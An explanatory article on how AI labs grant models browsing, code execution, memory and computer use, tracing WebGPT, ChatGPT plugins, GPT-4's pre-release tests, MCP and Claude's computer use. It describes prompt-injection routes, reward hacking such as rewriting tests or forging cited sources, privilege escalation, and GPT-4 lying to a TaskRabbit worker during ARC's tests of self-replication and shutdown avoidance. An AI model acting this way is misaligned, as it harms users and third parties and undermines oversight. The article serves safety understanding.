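# How AI labs decide to give models internet access, code execution and other tools

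## What access means and where it is granted

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a web page, run a calculation on a computer or send a message. Tool access is permission for a model to do such things through software. A developer connects the model to a browser, a code runner or an email account, and the text the model produces then operates those tools. AI companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have widened this access in steps since 2021, both in the products they sell and, less visibly, when they train models, test them and use them for their own work.

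### How a text model comes to act

A model uses tools in a loop. It receives the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the tool and fills in the inputs. A separate program, the harness, carries out the call. According to OpenAI's guide for programmers, the harness then sends the model the tool descriptions, the original request, the call and its result. The model writes either another call or a final answer. People call a model an agent when it works towards a goal over many such rounds.

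Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." A developer can therefore limit access at several steps, by leaving a tool off the model's list, having the harness hold a call until a person approves it, confining the computer on which the call runs, or inspecting the result before the model receives it. Control of these steps is often split. The developer's own software executes calls to most tools, but Anthropic's servers execute calls to web search and a few others, and one request can set off several searches before the developer sees any output.

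Suppose a landlord asks a model to find Portugal's latest inflation rate, calculate the new rent on a 900-euro flat if it rises by that rate, and email the result to the tenant. Without tools, the model can give a rate from its training data, which is probably out of date, do the sum in text and draft the email but not send it. With a search tool, it writes a query and the harness returns the text of a page with the current rate, say 2.4 per cent. With code execution, it writes a one-line program and gets back 921.60. Code execution makes little difference for this sum, but it would matter for ten years of monthly figures and three hundred flats. With an email tool, the model writes an address and a message, and the harness sends them. The search only brought in text, whereas the email goes to a third person and the landlord cannot recall it.

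The tools also affect one another, because text on the web page can now influence the email. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which Anthropic describes as a cyberattack that feeds malicious instructions to a model so that it overrides its earlier directions or does something the user never intended. The page with the inflation rate might contain a hidden instruction to send the tenant's details to another address. The harness adds that instruction to the same conversation as the landlord's request, and the model has no certain way to tell the two apart.

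Developers train models to resist such instructions, but the training doesn't always work. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide to the feature that lets Claude operate a desktop, warns that Claude will sometimes follow commands it finds in content even when they conflict with the user's. Anthropic therefore adds classifiers, which are separate automated checks on a model's inputs or outputs, to scan page text and screenshots. When they flag a likely injection, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user.

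### Four kinds of access

Web browsing lets a model find and read pages and, in its broader forms, act on them. In the most limited form, the model never accesses a live site. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting in which ChatGPT can search and retrieve only pages that OpenAI has already indexed or saved. This makes queries less likely to reach an outside search provider. It offers less protection against malicious instructions, which OpenAI acknowledges a saved page can still contain.

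Live internet access, the ability to contact real websites and services, also creates a risk of leaking data, even when the model only reads pages. A web address can carry data, so a model that composes its own addresses could pass a secret to whoever runs the site. For this reason, in early 2026 Anthropic limited its page-fetching tool to addresses that the user had supplied or that had appeared in earlier results. Customers could restrict it further with an allowlist, which names the only sites the tool may visit.

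Full control of a browser gives a model much wider access. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives Claude 27 actions by default, including clicking, typing and filling in forms. Four more, including uploading files and running scripts inside a page, stay off until the customer enables them. These settings don't fully separate reading from acting, because on some sites just fetching an address changes data. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* lists this as a risk.

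Code execution means running programs that the model has written, and the risk depends mostly on where they run. Developers usually run them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the model's actions can affect. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* uses a sandbox with a single processor, 5 GiB of memory and no outbound connections, so Claude cannot download a software library that the sandbox lacks.

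That hampers software work, so developers also offer sandboxes with partly open networks. In the cloud environments that Anthropic rents to customers, the "limited" mode blocks all outside hosts by default, and the customer can list exceptions. Another setting opens the public registries from which programmers download libraries, along with code-hosting sites such as GitHub. If a permitted service can forward requests, the sandbox can reach the internet through it. The list of permitted hosts does not show this indirect access, so each service deserves a separate check.

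The "unrestricted" mode allows connections to every host that isn't on a safety blocklist. Programs in the sandbox can then post data, submit forms, create accounts, and send out any file or password stored there. Anthropic tells customers not to rely on the model to behave well here: "Model behavior is not a security control." The company explains that an agent may act on outside sites in ways nobody requested and may try a different approach after a site blocks it.

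Computer use means operating a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with a click or some typing, and the harness performs the action and sends back the next screenshot. This means nobody has to build a connection to each application. It also makes limits harder to write, because the harness receives the same kind of command whether a click may open a menu or confirm a payment.

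Anthropic gives Claude narrow access to a computer by supplying a virtual desktop inside a container, with its own browser and office programs. It also offers wider access by letting Claude work on a user's actual desktop, outside any sandbox. There, it requires the user's permission for each application and blocks some applications by default.

Persistent memory is information that a model keeps from one session to later ones. Anthropic's *Memory tool* provides a folder of files that Claude checks before starting a task and adds to as it works. The landlord's folder might hold tenants' addresses and notes on past rent rises. Access is narrowest when people fill the store and the model can only read it. It widens when the model can also write to the store, and again when many sessions share it, so that the model in one session can read what was written in another.

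Anthropic's *Using agent memory* covers all of these, with read and write access as the default. It also describes a version history that lets a customer trace each change and restore an earlier text. The history is useful after a prompt injection, because a malicious instruction saved in a memory file can steer later sessions that never visit the original page.

### Approval before action

For any of these tools, a developer must also decide whether someone approves an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes three settings for customers: run every call, hold every call for a person, or have an automated check run the safe calls, deny the dangerous ones and refer the unclear ones to a person. The check uses the user's own messages, but not web pages or tool results, as evidence of what the user wants. This is a sensible defence against prompt injection, but Anthropic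 points out that if a customer's software passes along a stranger's text as a user message, the check treats that text as evidence of what the user wants.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, which covers the coding agent Codex, distinguishes isolation from approval. The sandbox determines what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. A sandbox can block a forbidden connection every time, but it cannot tell a proper email from an improper one. A person can, though their attention may fade after a few dozen prompts in a day. Claude can return several desktop actions at once, enough to complete a multistep operation in one turn, so Anthropic advises customers who want human confirmation to place it before each action. Anthropic notes that if a customer turns the prompts off, the system relies on the isolation boundary for protection.

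### Four places where developers grant access

A developer can give a model the same browser or code runner in training, evaluation, internal company work and a public product. The safeguards differ across these settings because a mistake would affect different people and the developer has different reasons for granting access.

Models first get access to tools during training. Anthropic has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs that used the exact formats of its own tools, such as those for running commands and controlling a browser. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the developer sets tasks, scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. There are too many attempts for people to approve every action, and the model may not yet have been trained to refuse harmful requests. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on controls in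 the environment, using sandboxes, saved web pages and automated monitoring.

Reward hacking, a typical failure in training, means earning a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, a model asked to repair a program until it passes its tests may rewrite the tests instead. Wider tool access tends to create more ways to do this, some of which may take the model outside the task altogether.

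In an evaluation, the developer's own staff or an outside organisation tests what a model can do and how it behaves. Evaluators often need to grant wide access, since they learn little about a model's hacking skill if it lacks the tools a hacker would use. They also remove safeguards, because if a model scores zero by refusing every hacking task, they cannot tell whether it has the skill.

That difference matters because refusals can fail. Users find wordings that get around them, and anyone who obtains the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) can train the refusals away. So evaluators may switch off the classifiers and use a version of the model with little or no refusal training, to estimate what it could do if every safeguard failed. The developer can then choose safeguards to match that estimate. Testing the finished product with its safeguards on is also worthwhile, but it measures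 the safeguards more than the model's underlying ability.

The drawback of this method is that a capable model works on deliberately dangerous tasks without its usual restraints, so the sandbox and the people monitoring the test matter a great deal. Live internet access makes the choice harder still, because it makes a test more realistic but also means that a mistake can affect somebody else's computer.

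Internal use means that a developer's own staff work with a model, often before any public release. The company knows these users and can set rules for them, so deliberate misuse is less of a worry than with the public. But the agent may work on systems that hold source code and passwords, and an unreleased model may have had less testing. OpenAI (2026) reported that when its staff use Codex, the agent has no open-ended network access, its web searches draw only on OpenAI's saved pages, and unfamiliar domains require approval. Administrators also enforce certain settings that users cannot override.

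AI systems do some of the oversight in this arrangement. A second AI agent can approve low-risk requests in the user's place, and when a security alert comes in, another AI system examines the logs and passes its analysis to the security team. OpenAI gives no figures for how often these controls stopped or missed a harmful action, so its account is better evidence of what the company intends than of how well the controls work. Developers can also use chain-of-thought monitoring, an automated review of a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct.

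A public product exposes the most people to risk, and the developer knows the least about them. Some users will try to misuse the tools, others will connect their email without much thought, and the pages a model reads can come from anyone. Refusals, classifiers, permission prompts and cautious defaults therefore matter more here than in a test of raw ability. Business customers who build on the model also take on some of the responsibility for safeguards. Anthropic advises them to use a dedicated account with few privileges if a task requires a login, to keep human confirmation for changes to accounts, and to get their own users' consent. They can also ask Anthropic to turn off the prompt-injection classifiers. As a result, two products built on the same model may offer quite different protection.

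Outsiders learn about these choices largely from two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which safeguards dangerous capabilities require and who must give approval. A system card is a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes when it releases the model. The public may therefore learn what access a model had during training or testing only months later.

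## WebGPT, 2021: live web access during training

In December 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a research version of its language model GPT-3 that looked up answers on the live web. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe in *WebGPT* how they built it and briefly discuss whether its web access was safe. The model had that access both during and after training, so OpenAI had to judge the risk before it knew how the trained model would behave.

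### The text browser

The researchers built a text-only browser that GPT-3 could operate by writing commands. At each step, the software gave the model a summary containing the question, the visible part of the page and a record of its past actions. The model replied with one command and then received a new summary, which was its only memory of earlier steps.

The model could use ten commands. It could send a query to Microsoft's Bing search engine, follow a numbered link, go back a page, find a phrase, scroll up, scroll down or jump to the top. It could also quote a passage, which the software saved as a reference with the page's title and domain. The last two commands ended the browsing, either to write an answer or to skip the question as nonsensical or controversial. The software ignored anything else the model wrote but counted it towards a limit on actions, which was 100 in the main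 evaluations.

The model then received the question again with its saved passages and wrote an answer that cited them. When asked why people treat certain words as "bad", it relied on pages from Vermont Public Radio, a University of Virginia news site and the language-teaching company Babbel.

The model had no commands for typing into a page, submitting a form, logging in, or entering a web address of its own choosing. A script fetched each page and reduced it to plain text. In effect, the researchers allowlisted actions but placed very few limits on sites. They removed links to Reddit and Quora and blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or its reference answer. These filters stopped the model from copying answers, so they protected the training data and scores more than websites.

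### Demonstrations and preferences

GPT-3 could not produce commands in the right format without human demonstrations. Contractors used a graphical version of the browser to answer about 6,000 questions, most from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Answers took about 15 minutes on average. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the contractors' commands, a method called behaviour cloning.

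Imitation alone was unlikely to produce answers much better than the contractors' own. The researchers therefore collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a person chose the better of two answers to the same question. They asked contractors to judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, not to research the facts independently, which would have been slow and subjective.

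From most of these comparisons the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and the gap between two scores corresponds to a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73 per cent of the time.

The researchers tried two ways of using these scores. One was rejection sampling, in which the model answered the same question up to 64 times and the reward model picked the best answer. The other was reinforcement learning, with a penalty if the model drifted too far from the imitation model, the version trained on demonstrations. Rejection sampling worked better. People preferred its answers to the imitation model's 68 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for reinforcement learning. Combining the two added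 little, so the best WebGPT model used only imitation and rejection sampling. People preferred its answers to the contractors' 56 per cent of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69 per cent of the time.

The researchers ran reinforcement learning on the live web, with 256 copies of the browser in parallel. Their published settings imply that the largest model produced roughly 1.2 million outputs in that run, including browsing commands and written answers. Nobody could approve each click, so safety depended on what the browser allowed and how capable the model was.

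### Why the researchers judged the risk very low

Nakano and colleagues illustrate the danger with Wikipedia. If the browser had let the model fill in forms, the model could have edited a Wikipedia article to support its answer and then quoted the article as a reference. Contractors rewarded answers with reliable-looking references, so the forgery would have scored well. The researchers thought that reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behaviour if the model happened to try it, even though no contractor had demonstrated it. This would be reward hacking that also harmed people outside the laboratory, since anyone reading the article would see the false text.

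WebGPT had no obvious way to create a bad source, but the researchers noted that their method encouraged it to pick references that contractors would find convincing, whether or not they reflected the evidence fairly. They saw early signs of this in the model's habit of accepting a question's assumptions. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

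That was the main reason they rated the risk "very low". Through the browser, the model could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, so it could not directly edit Wikipedia. The word "directly" matters because opening a link changes data on some sites.

The researchers also accepted that a sufficiently capable system could "escalate these privileges", turning its limited access into wider access. They cited *Crystal Society*, a science-fiction novel by Max Harms, for this point. They did not explain how a system would do it, but it might, for example, seek out such links or exploit a flaw in a website or the browser software. The researchers thought WebGPT was far less capable than this would require.

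That judgement seems reasonable for a model that still misread web pages, but Nakano and colleagues based it on argument and report no experiment on whether WebGPT could get around its limits. They credit two colleagues with computer security support and mention no separate body that reviewed or approved the access. As far as the published account shows, the decision was made within the research project.

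The researchers did not expect the same reasoning to be enough for later models. They wrote that "as the capabilities of models increase, so should the burden of proof" for the safety of giving them web access, "even at train time". A short argument about the list of commands might be enough for a weak model, but a developer with a much stronger one would need better evidence before connecting it. Access during training matters because developers often concentrate their safety tests on the finished model, and a model trained on the live web has already taken many actions there by then. The principle is hard to apply as written because the researchers did not say what would count as proof, at what level of capability the standard should rise, or who should decide whether a developer had met it.

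The WebGPT paper's one practical suggestion was to use "tripwire tests" to catch exploitative behaviour early. The paper gave no design, but in such a test the developer usually creates an opportunity for misconduct that can do no real damage and watches whether the model takes it. For WebGPT, the researchers might have hosted a fake encyclopedia with a working edit button, which a model answering questions honestly would have no reason to press. If the model began to edit pages and then quote them, the researchers would learn that training was rewarding forgery, and could stop before the model had access to a real form.

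A tripwire gives useful evidence when it goes off, but the result is harder to interpret when it doesn't. It covers only the kinds of misconduct its designers thought of, and a capable model might recognise it and behave well there while misbehaving elsewhere. So tripwires are probably least reliable for the models the researchers were most worried about.

By 2026, neither condition behind the "very low" rating still held. Developers had let models fill in forms, log in to websites and run code, and some models had gained internet access from training environments meant to be closed.

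### The Codex sandbox

OpenAI had dealt with code execution five months before WebGPT. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced Codex, a family of GPT models trained further on public code from GitHub. (OpenAI later reused the name for its coding agent.) To measure the models' skill, the researchers wrote 164 programming problems, each with several automatic tests, and counted a program as correct if it passed them. This meant running whatever the model wrote. A full evaluation of one model used 200 attempts per problem, or 32,800 programs, far too many for anyone to read before running them.

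The researchers treated all of these programs as untrusted. They pointed out that the intent behind public code is unknown, that GitHub is known to contain malicious programs, and that model-written programs are often wrong. A sandbox would be justified even if the model only made mistakes, because a faulty program could delete the wrong files.

Chen and colleagues wanted to stop a program from modifying the host computer or its network, establishing a lasting presence on them, reaching sensitive resources, or sending data out. Containers, a common way of isolating programs, can share resources with the host, and a malicious program might use that to compromise it. The researchers therefore added gVisor, software that gives the program an emulated version of those resources. Firewall rules blocked all incoming and outgoing connections except those needed to control the experiment.

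OpenAI did not rely on either model to behave well. Codex could write any program, but the program had almost no network access, while WebGPT could visit most of the public web using only ten commands. Combining the two kinds of access would have been much riskier, because a short program with an open connection can submit the kind of form that WebGPT's browser left out. Separate safety arguments for each tool would therefore not have covered using them together.

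### The argument over web access

WebGPT also started an argument among people who work on AI risk, much of it on the forum LessWrong. Some worried that OpenAI was setting a precedent against "boxing", their term for keeping an AI system cut off from the outside world.

Jacob Hilton, one of WebGPT's leaders, responded to this worry in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022), a post explaining the motivation for the project. He took the concern seriously but thought the case for it was weak. He argued that models need less access to cause harm as they become more capable, so restricting access by putting them in a box would add little safety unless the box were very tight, which would hinder research in ways that were hard to justify. He favoured careful risk assessment and monitoring, and saw an advantage in running such experiments early, because problems would emerge while the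 stakes were low and labs would get practice in handling them.

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, disagreed in August 2022. He objected to the direction of the research, which he described as roughly reinforcement learning on the internet, though he did not think connecting GPT-3 to the internet was dangerous in itself. The research rewarded models for acting on their own where actions can have permanent side effects and people can't easily supervise them, and he expected other developers to copy it. He also thought Hilton's first argument supported the opposite conclusion, because if a capable model needs only a little access to do harm, that is a reason to restrict access more. Habryka accepted the case for finding problems early, but wanted much stronger safeguards and a clear statement that this kind of research should soon stop.

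Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, defended the project. He argued that boxing gives up a lot of usefulness for very little safety, and that weaker models with more freedom to act would be better than smarter models in tight boxes. He thought a model clever enough to be dangerous with web access would very likely be dangerous without it. He also disputed Habryka's description of the training. WebGPT's rewards came from human judgements of its answers, not from long-term effects on the internet. He expected that if a successor started to cheat, researchers would learn a good deal and there would be almost no direct harm.

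Christiano was not neutral, since Nakano and colleagues thank him and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project. He recalled telling the team that the case for serious risk looked very weak, and believed that OpenAI would probably not have gone ahead if someone had made a stronger case. His recollection suggests that informal discussion had some influence on the decision, although he acknowledged having only indirect knowledge of how OpenAI decided.

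Christiano and Habryka disagreed partly about how much of the risk from OpenAI's activities came from WebGPT. Christiano said he would see the matter very differently if it accounted for more than 0.1 per cent. Habryka thought 1 per cent was a more sensible starting point, given how many of the company's researchers worked on it. Habryka's figure included the effect of speeding up AI development, while Christiano's was for the direct risk. Neither had measurements to support his estimate. Christiano conceded that the strongest argument against the work was that an impressive demonstration might attract more people to the area.

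The two sides disagreed less about side effects. Hilton suggested that training models on tasks that actually require changes in the real world was one "bright line" that developers should think carefully about before crossing. WebGPT could complete its task by reading pages and writing an answer, so training it did not cross that line, whereas training a model to book flights or send emails on live services would.

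## ChatGPT plugins and Code Interpreter, 2023: tools reach the public

WebGPT had remained a research project. On 23 March 2023, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users similar tools, called "plugins". The launch post, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), describes two tools run by OpenAI, a web browser and a code runner called Code Interpreter, and a way for other companies to connect their own services. OpenAI expected plugins to make answers more accurate and current. It also acknowledged that they could help people defraud or mislead others, and that the model might take harmful actions by mistake.

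### What each tool could reach

The browser, like WebGPT's, showed the model text-only pages and searched with Bing. It could send only GET requests, the kind that normally fetch a page. Submitting a form usually takes a different kind of request, so the model could look up a flight with the browser but not book one. OpenAI wrote that this limit "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain risks.

OpenAI ran the browser separately from the rest of its infrastructure and capped the traffic it sent to websites. The browser identified itself to sites as "ChatGPT-User". OpenAI also configured it to obey robots.txt, a file where a site's owner lists the pages that automated programs should not visit. Unlike WebGPT's filters, these limits mainly protected website owners.

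Code Interpreter ran programs written in the Python language inside a firewalled sandbox with temporary disk space. Its session lasted as long as the conversation, up to a time limit that OpenAI did not specify, so the model could build on earlier results. Users could upload a spreadsheet, ask for an analysis and download the result. OpenAI blocked internet access from the code, as it had for the Codex models in 2021. It conceded that this made the tool less useful but called it "the right initial tradeoff". (It later turned internet access into a setting for its coding agent.)

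Third-party plugins had the widest reach because they could act on outside services. Twelve companies built the first ones, including the travel agency Expedia, the grocery service Instacart and the messaging company Slack. Each company wrote a description of its plugin, which the model received once a user enabled the plugin. In a guide to the plugin store, MIT Sloan noted a limit of three plugins per session and warned that OpenAI did not directly verify the third-party services.

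OpenAI kept its own browser from submitting forms, while other companies' plugins could place orders. There is some logic to this, since a company that builds an interface for a model can choose which actions to offer, whereas a general browser exposes every form on the web. But the protection depends on how carefully each company designs its interface.

The launch also came close to a "bright line" drawn a year earlier by Jacob Hilton, whom OpenAI lists as a contributor to plugins. His line was against training models on tasks that require real-world changes. OpenAI said the model behind third-party plugins "knows when and how" to use them, but did not explain in the launch post how the model learned this or whether its training involved live services.

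### Red-team findings and the order of release

Before the launch, OpenAI's staff and outside collaborators red-teamed plugins, meaning they attacked them to find weaknesses. OpenAI reported that without safeguards, plugins could carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions, and misuse information they received. The company used these findings to restrict risky behaviour, make it clearer to users when a plugin was operating, and justify a gradual release.

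OpenAI gave no figures for how often the attacks worked before or after it added safeguards. It also did not say what result would have delayed the launch or who approved the launch. The findings show that the testers looked for the right problems, but they are weak evidence that OpenAI had solved those problems.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give the release dates. Plus was the paid plan for individuals, and Enterprise, which began in August, was a plan for companies.

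| Date in 2023 | What OpenAI did | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Began an early test of all three tools | Some developers and Plus subscribers from a waitlist |
| 12 May | Moved browsing and third-party plugins to beta | All Plus subscribers who switched them on, over about a week |
| 3 July | Disabled browsing | Nobody |
| 6 July | Moved Code Interpreter to beta | All Plus subscribers who switched it on, over about a week |
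| 27 September | Restored browsing | Plus and Enterprise users |
| 17 October | Took browsing out of beta | Plus and Enterprise users, with no beta switch |

Plus subscribers got third-party plugins eight weeks before Code Interpreter, although the code sandbox had no internet access and so could affect the outside world less. OpenAI did not explain this order, and cost or product readiness may have mattered more than safety. A gradual release limits how many people an undiscovered flaw can affect, but OpenAI chose the larger groups by subscription, which indicates little about whether someone will use a tool carefully.

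### The test of GPT-4 before release

The plugins worked with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released nine days earlier. Before that release, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano. ARC wanted to know whether the model could copy itself to new computers and gather resources without human help. OpenAI summarised the results in the system card included in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

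ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this agent, running on a rented cloud computer with a little money and an account for a language model service, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down. It also tested the agent on smaller tasks that could be part of this, including carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, making sensible high-level plans, hiding its traces on the current server and hiring people online for small jobs.

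The versions ARC tested were ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. In one component task that became famous, the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, so it messaged a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

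*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised researchers, reports that ARC's researchers supplied the TaskRabbit login, suggested hiring a worker, and clicked and typed for the model because it could not browse. The model came up with the lie itself. Some media coverage overstated the model's role by presenting this as a model hiring a human on its own initiative. The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could deceive someone when that helped with a task, but poor evidence that it could have planned and carried out the whole task alone.

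ARC also tested only earlier versions of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune them, meaning train them further for these tasks. The final model had a longer context (the amount of text it could take in at once) and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that both improvements were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions. It wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the released model's risky capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-4 without those experiments, and then began connecting it to tools.

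In December, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) provided part of the missing evidence in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, which tested four agents on 12 tasks. The team had worked at ARC and now called itself METR. Two agents used the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released to programmers, one used a pre-release version of GPT-4, and one used Anthropic's Claude. All four could run commands, and three could also browse the web and delegate to other agents.

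A human overseer checked actions that would affect the real world and sometimes simulated their results. When an agent refused a task, the overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the agent continue. The researchers did this because they wanted to measure ability rather than willingness.

The agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested completed only the easiest tasks. In a phishing test on a student who had consented, one agent researched a different person with the same name. The researchers concluded that these agents were "far from capable" of surviving and spreading on their own. This suggests that OpenAI's bet on the released model was correct, at least about replication. But the researchers did not test the versions of GPT-4 that supported plugins, which they thought could plausibly make more capable agents. They also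 expected that fine-tuning could produce much more competent ones.

One OpenAI test resembled plugins more closely. A red teamer gave GPT-4 chemistry tools that could search the literature, look up molecules, search the web, propose modified compounds and check whether a supplier sold them. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the model found alternative compounds that were available to buy. OpenAI warned in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that someone could use the same approach to find alternatives to dangerous chemicals.

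The red teamer then tried to buy one of the compounds. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the red teamer's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier knew of the person's university connection or had made a mistake. The risk came from using several ordinary tools together. OpenAI concluded that developers should test powerful systems in the setting where people will use them. Its launch post for plugins does not report tests of particular plugin combinations, although users could enable several at once.

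### Why OpenAI withdrew browsing

On 3 July 2023, less than eight weeks after the beta began, OpenAI turned browsing off. It said that if a user asked for the full text of a web page, the tool "may inadvertently fulfill this request". Users had found that this let them read paywalled articles. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's Bing browsing feature disabled over paywall flaw* quotes the company as wanting to "do right by content owners".

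Microsoft already had a partial solution. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Shut Down Browse With Bing After Accessing Paywalled Content* quotes the head of Bing as saying that Microsoft's chatbot kept paywalled text out of its answers if the publisher had marked it as paywalled. The head of Bing also offered to alert OpenAI. Lazzaro (2023), in *ChatGPT plugs into the internet’s real-time data firehose—again*, reported that OpenAI had also cited privacy settings as a reason for the shutdown. OpenAI's own statements from July concern publishers' content, so that reason is better supported.

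OpenAI restored browsing after 86 days. It listed as updates that the browser now followed robots.txt and identified itself to websites, according to a statement quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Relaunches Browse With Bing Respecting Robots.txt Protocols*. OpenAI had promised both in March, so either the earlier version had not worked as described or the company was presenting existing features as new. The two measures let publishers block ChatGPT, but on their own they do not stop a model from reproducing a page it is allowed to read.

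OpenAI withdrew browsing to protect publishers' rights; no one had suggested that it might lead to a catastrophe. OpenAI could remove the feature for every user at once because it ran the browser itself. But as Lazzaro pointed out, people could still reach current pages through third-party extensions or Microsoft's chatbot, which also used GPT-4.

OpenAI ended third-party plugins for commercial reasons. In June 2023 Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said plugins had not yet found a market. According to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's community forum, users could not start new plugin conversations after 19 March 2024 and had until 9 April to continue old ones. KnowTechie quotes OpenAI's explanation that users and builders had taken up GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that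 the company introduced in November 2023.

### Function calling hands the choice to developers

By then OpenAI had given programmers a more general way to connect its models to tools. *Function calling and other API updates* (OpenAI, 2023), published on 13 June, introduced function calling for businesses and programmers who build software on OpenAI's models. It uses the usual loop of tool calls and results. Programmers decide which functions to offer the model and, as Willison (2023) explained, run them in their own code.

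Programmers had already been connecting models to other software themselves. With function calling, OpenAI made these connections more reliable by training its models to recognise when a function was needed and to write the call in the right format. OpenAI still decided who could use the models, and GPT-4 still had a waitlist, but developers did not need its approval for each function. In March OpenAI had chosen which kinds of request its browser could send. Now a developer could connect GPT-4 to a company's email or customer database and decide alone whether anyone checked the model's actions.

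OpenAI knew this carried risks. It cited a demonstration of prompt injection through a tool's output and acknowledged open research questions about using tools and models together safely. It gave developers sound but optional advice to take information only from trusted tools and to ask users to confirm before the software sent an email, posted online or bought something.

### The Model Context Protocol

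With function calling, programmers still had to write a separate connection for each service. In November 2024 Anthropic published a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), created by its engineers David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers. Anyone can write an MCP "server", a program that offers data and tools in a standard form, and any AI application that supports MCP can connect to it. Ten applications and fifty services might otherwise need 500 separate connections, but with MCP they need 60 pieces of software, one for each application and each service.

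Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub, the Postgres database and Puppeteer, a program for controlling a web browser. The payments company Block was an early adopter, and several makers of programming tools were adding support for the protocol. Willison (2024) wrote that in the first version, users configured Anthropic's desktop app to start servers on their own computers, and each server made its tools available to the model.

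This moved more of the decision to users. A person could give Claude access to a database or a browser by installing a server, without Anthropic knowing about it. OpenAI had been able to switch off browsing everywhere, but Anthropic could not do the same with a server. It could change its own app, but other companies' applications could also connect to the server. In its announcement, Anthropic promised "secure" connections but described no safety tests and did not mention prompt injection.

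The protocol's design allows several kinds of attack. OpenAI's 2023 warning about untrusted tool output applies to the results that a server returns. The server's author also writes the tool descriptions, and could hide instructions there that the model would read before making any calls. A server on a user's own computer is an ordinary program, so a malicious one could do damage without involving the model. A user might also install one server that reads private files and another that sends messages. Each could be reasonable alone, but together they would let an attacker use a successful prompt injection to steal the files and send them out.

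By 2026 OpenAI had adopted its competitor's protocol, MCP, in ChatGPT and had revived the name "plugins" for connected apps. In September it announced that supported plugins could use MCP to start an automated task when something changed in a connected app, for example when a message arrived in a channel the user had asked ChatGPT to follow. The user sets up the task in advance, but somebody else's message can start it. If that message contains a prompt injection, the user may not be watching when the model reads it.

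OpenAI gives its customers' administrators some control over these connections. According to its *ChatGPT Business release notes*, a company's administrator can decide which staff may use an app, which actions the app may take and when it must ask for confirmation. In a workplace that uses these settings, OpenAI, the app's maker, the administrator and the employee each decide part of what the model can do.

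## Computer use and browser control, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, a month before it published MCP, Anthropic released computer use as a public beta for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Computer use doesn't need a separate connection to each service. OpenAI and Google soon introduced agents that worked in a web browser in much the same way.

An agent that controls a browser can use almost any site its user can, including sites where the user is already logged in. A successful prompt injection can therefore do far more damage than it could have through WebGPT, which was limited to ten commands. Much of the developers' evidence for widening access came from tests of how often such attacks worked.

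### Claude's computer use beta

A screenshot is only an image, so the model has to work out where to click. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains that Claude counts how many pixels the cursor must move across and down. If a "Send" button is 840 pixels from the left edge and 610 from the top, Claude returns those numbers and the harness clicks there. Anthropic had to train Claude specifically to count pixels, because language models often struggle with it. Claude also saw the screen as a series of still pictures, so it could miss a notification that appeared between two of them.

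Anthropic trained Claude to use a computer with a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and for safety reasons gave it no internet access during this training. OpenAI, by contrast, had given WebGPT internet access during training. Anthropic's restriction limited only what Claude could affect while it was learning. Claude learned to use other software faster than Anthropic expected, and customers could then use it in a live browser.

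The model was still clumsy. It scored 14.9 per cent on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, compared with 7.7 per cent for the next-best model of its kind and 70 to 75 per cent for people. While Anthropic was filming demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a recording and lost the footage. In another session, it left a programming task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

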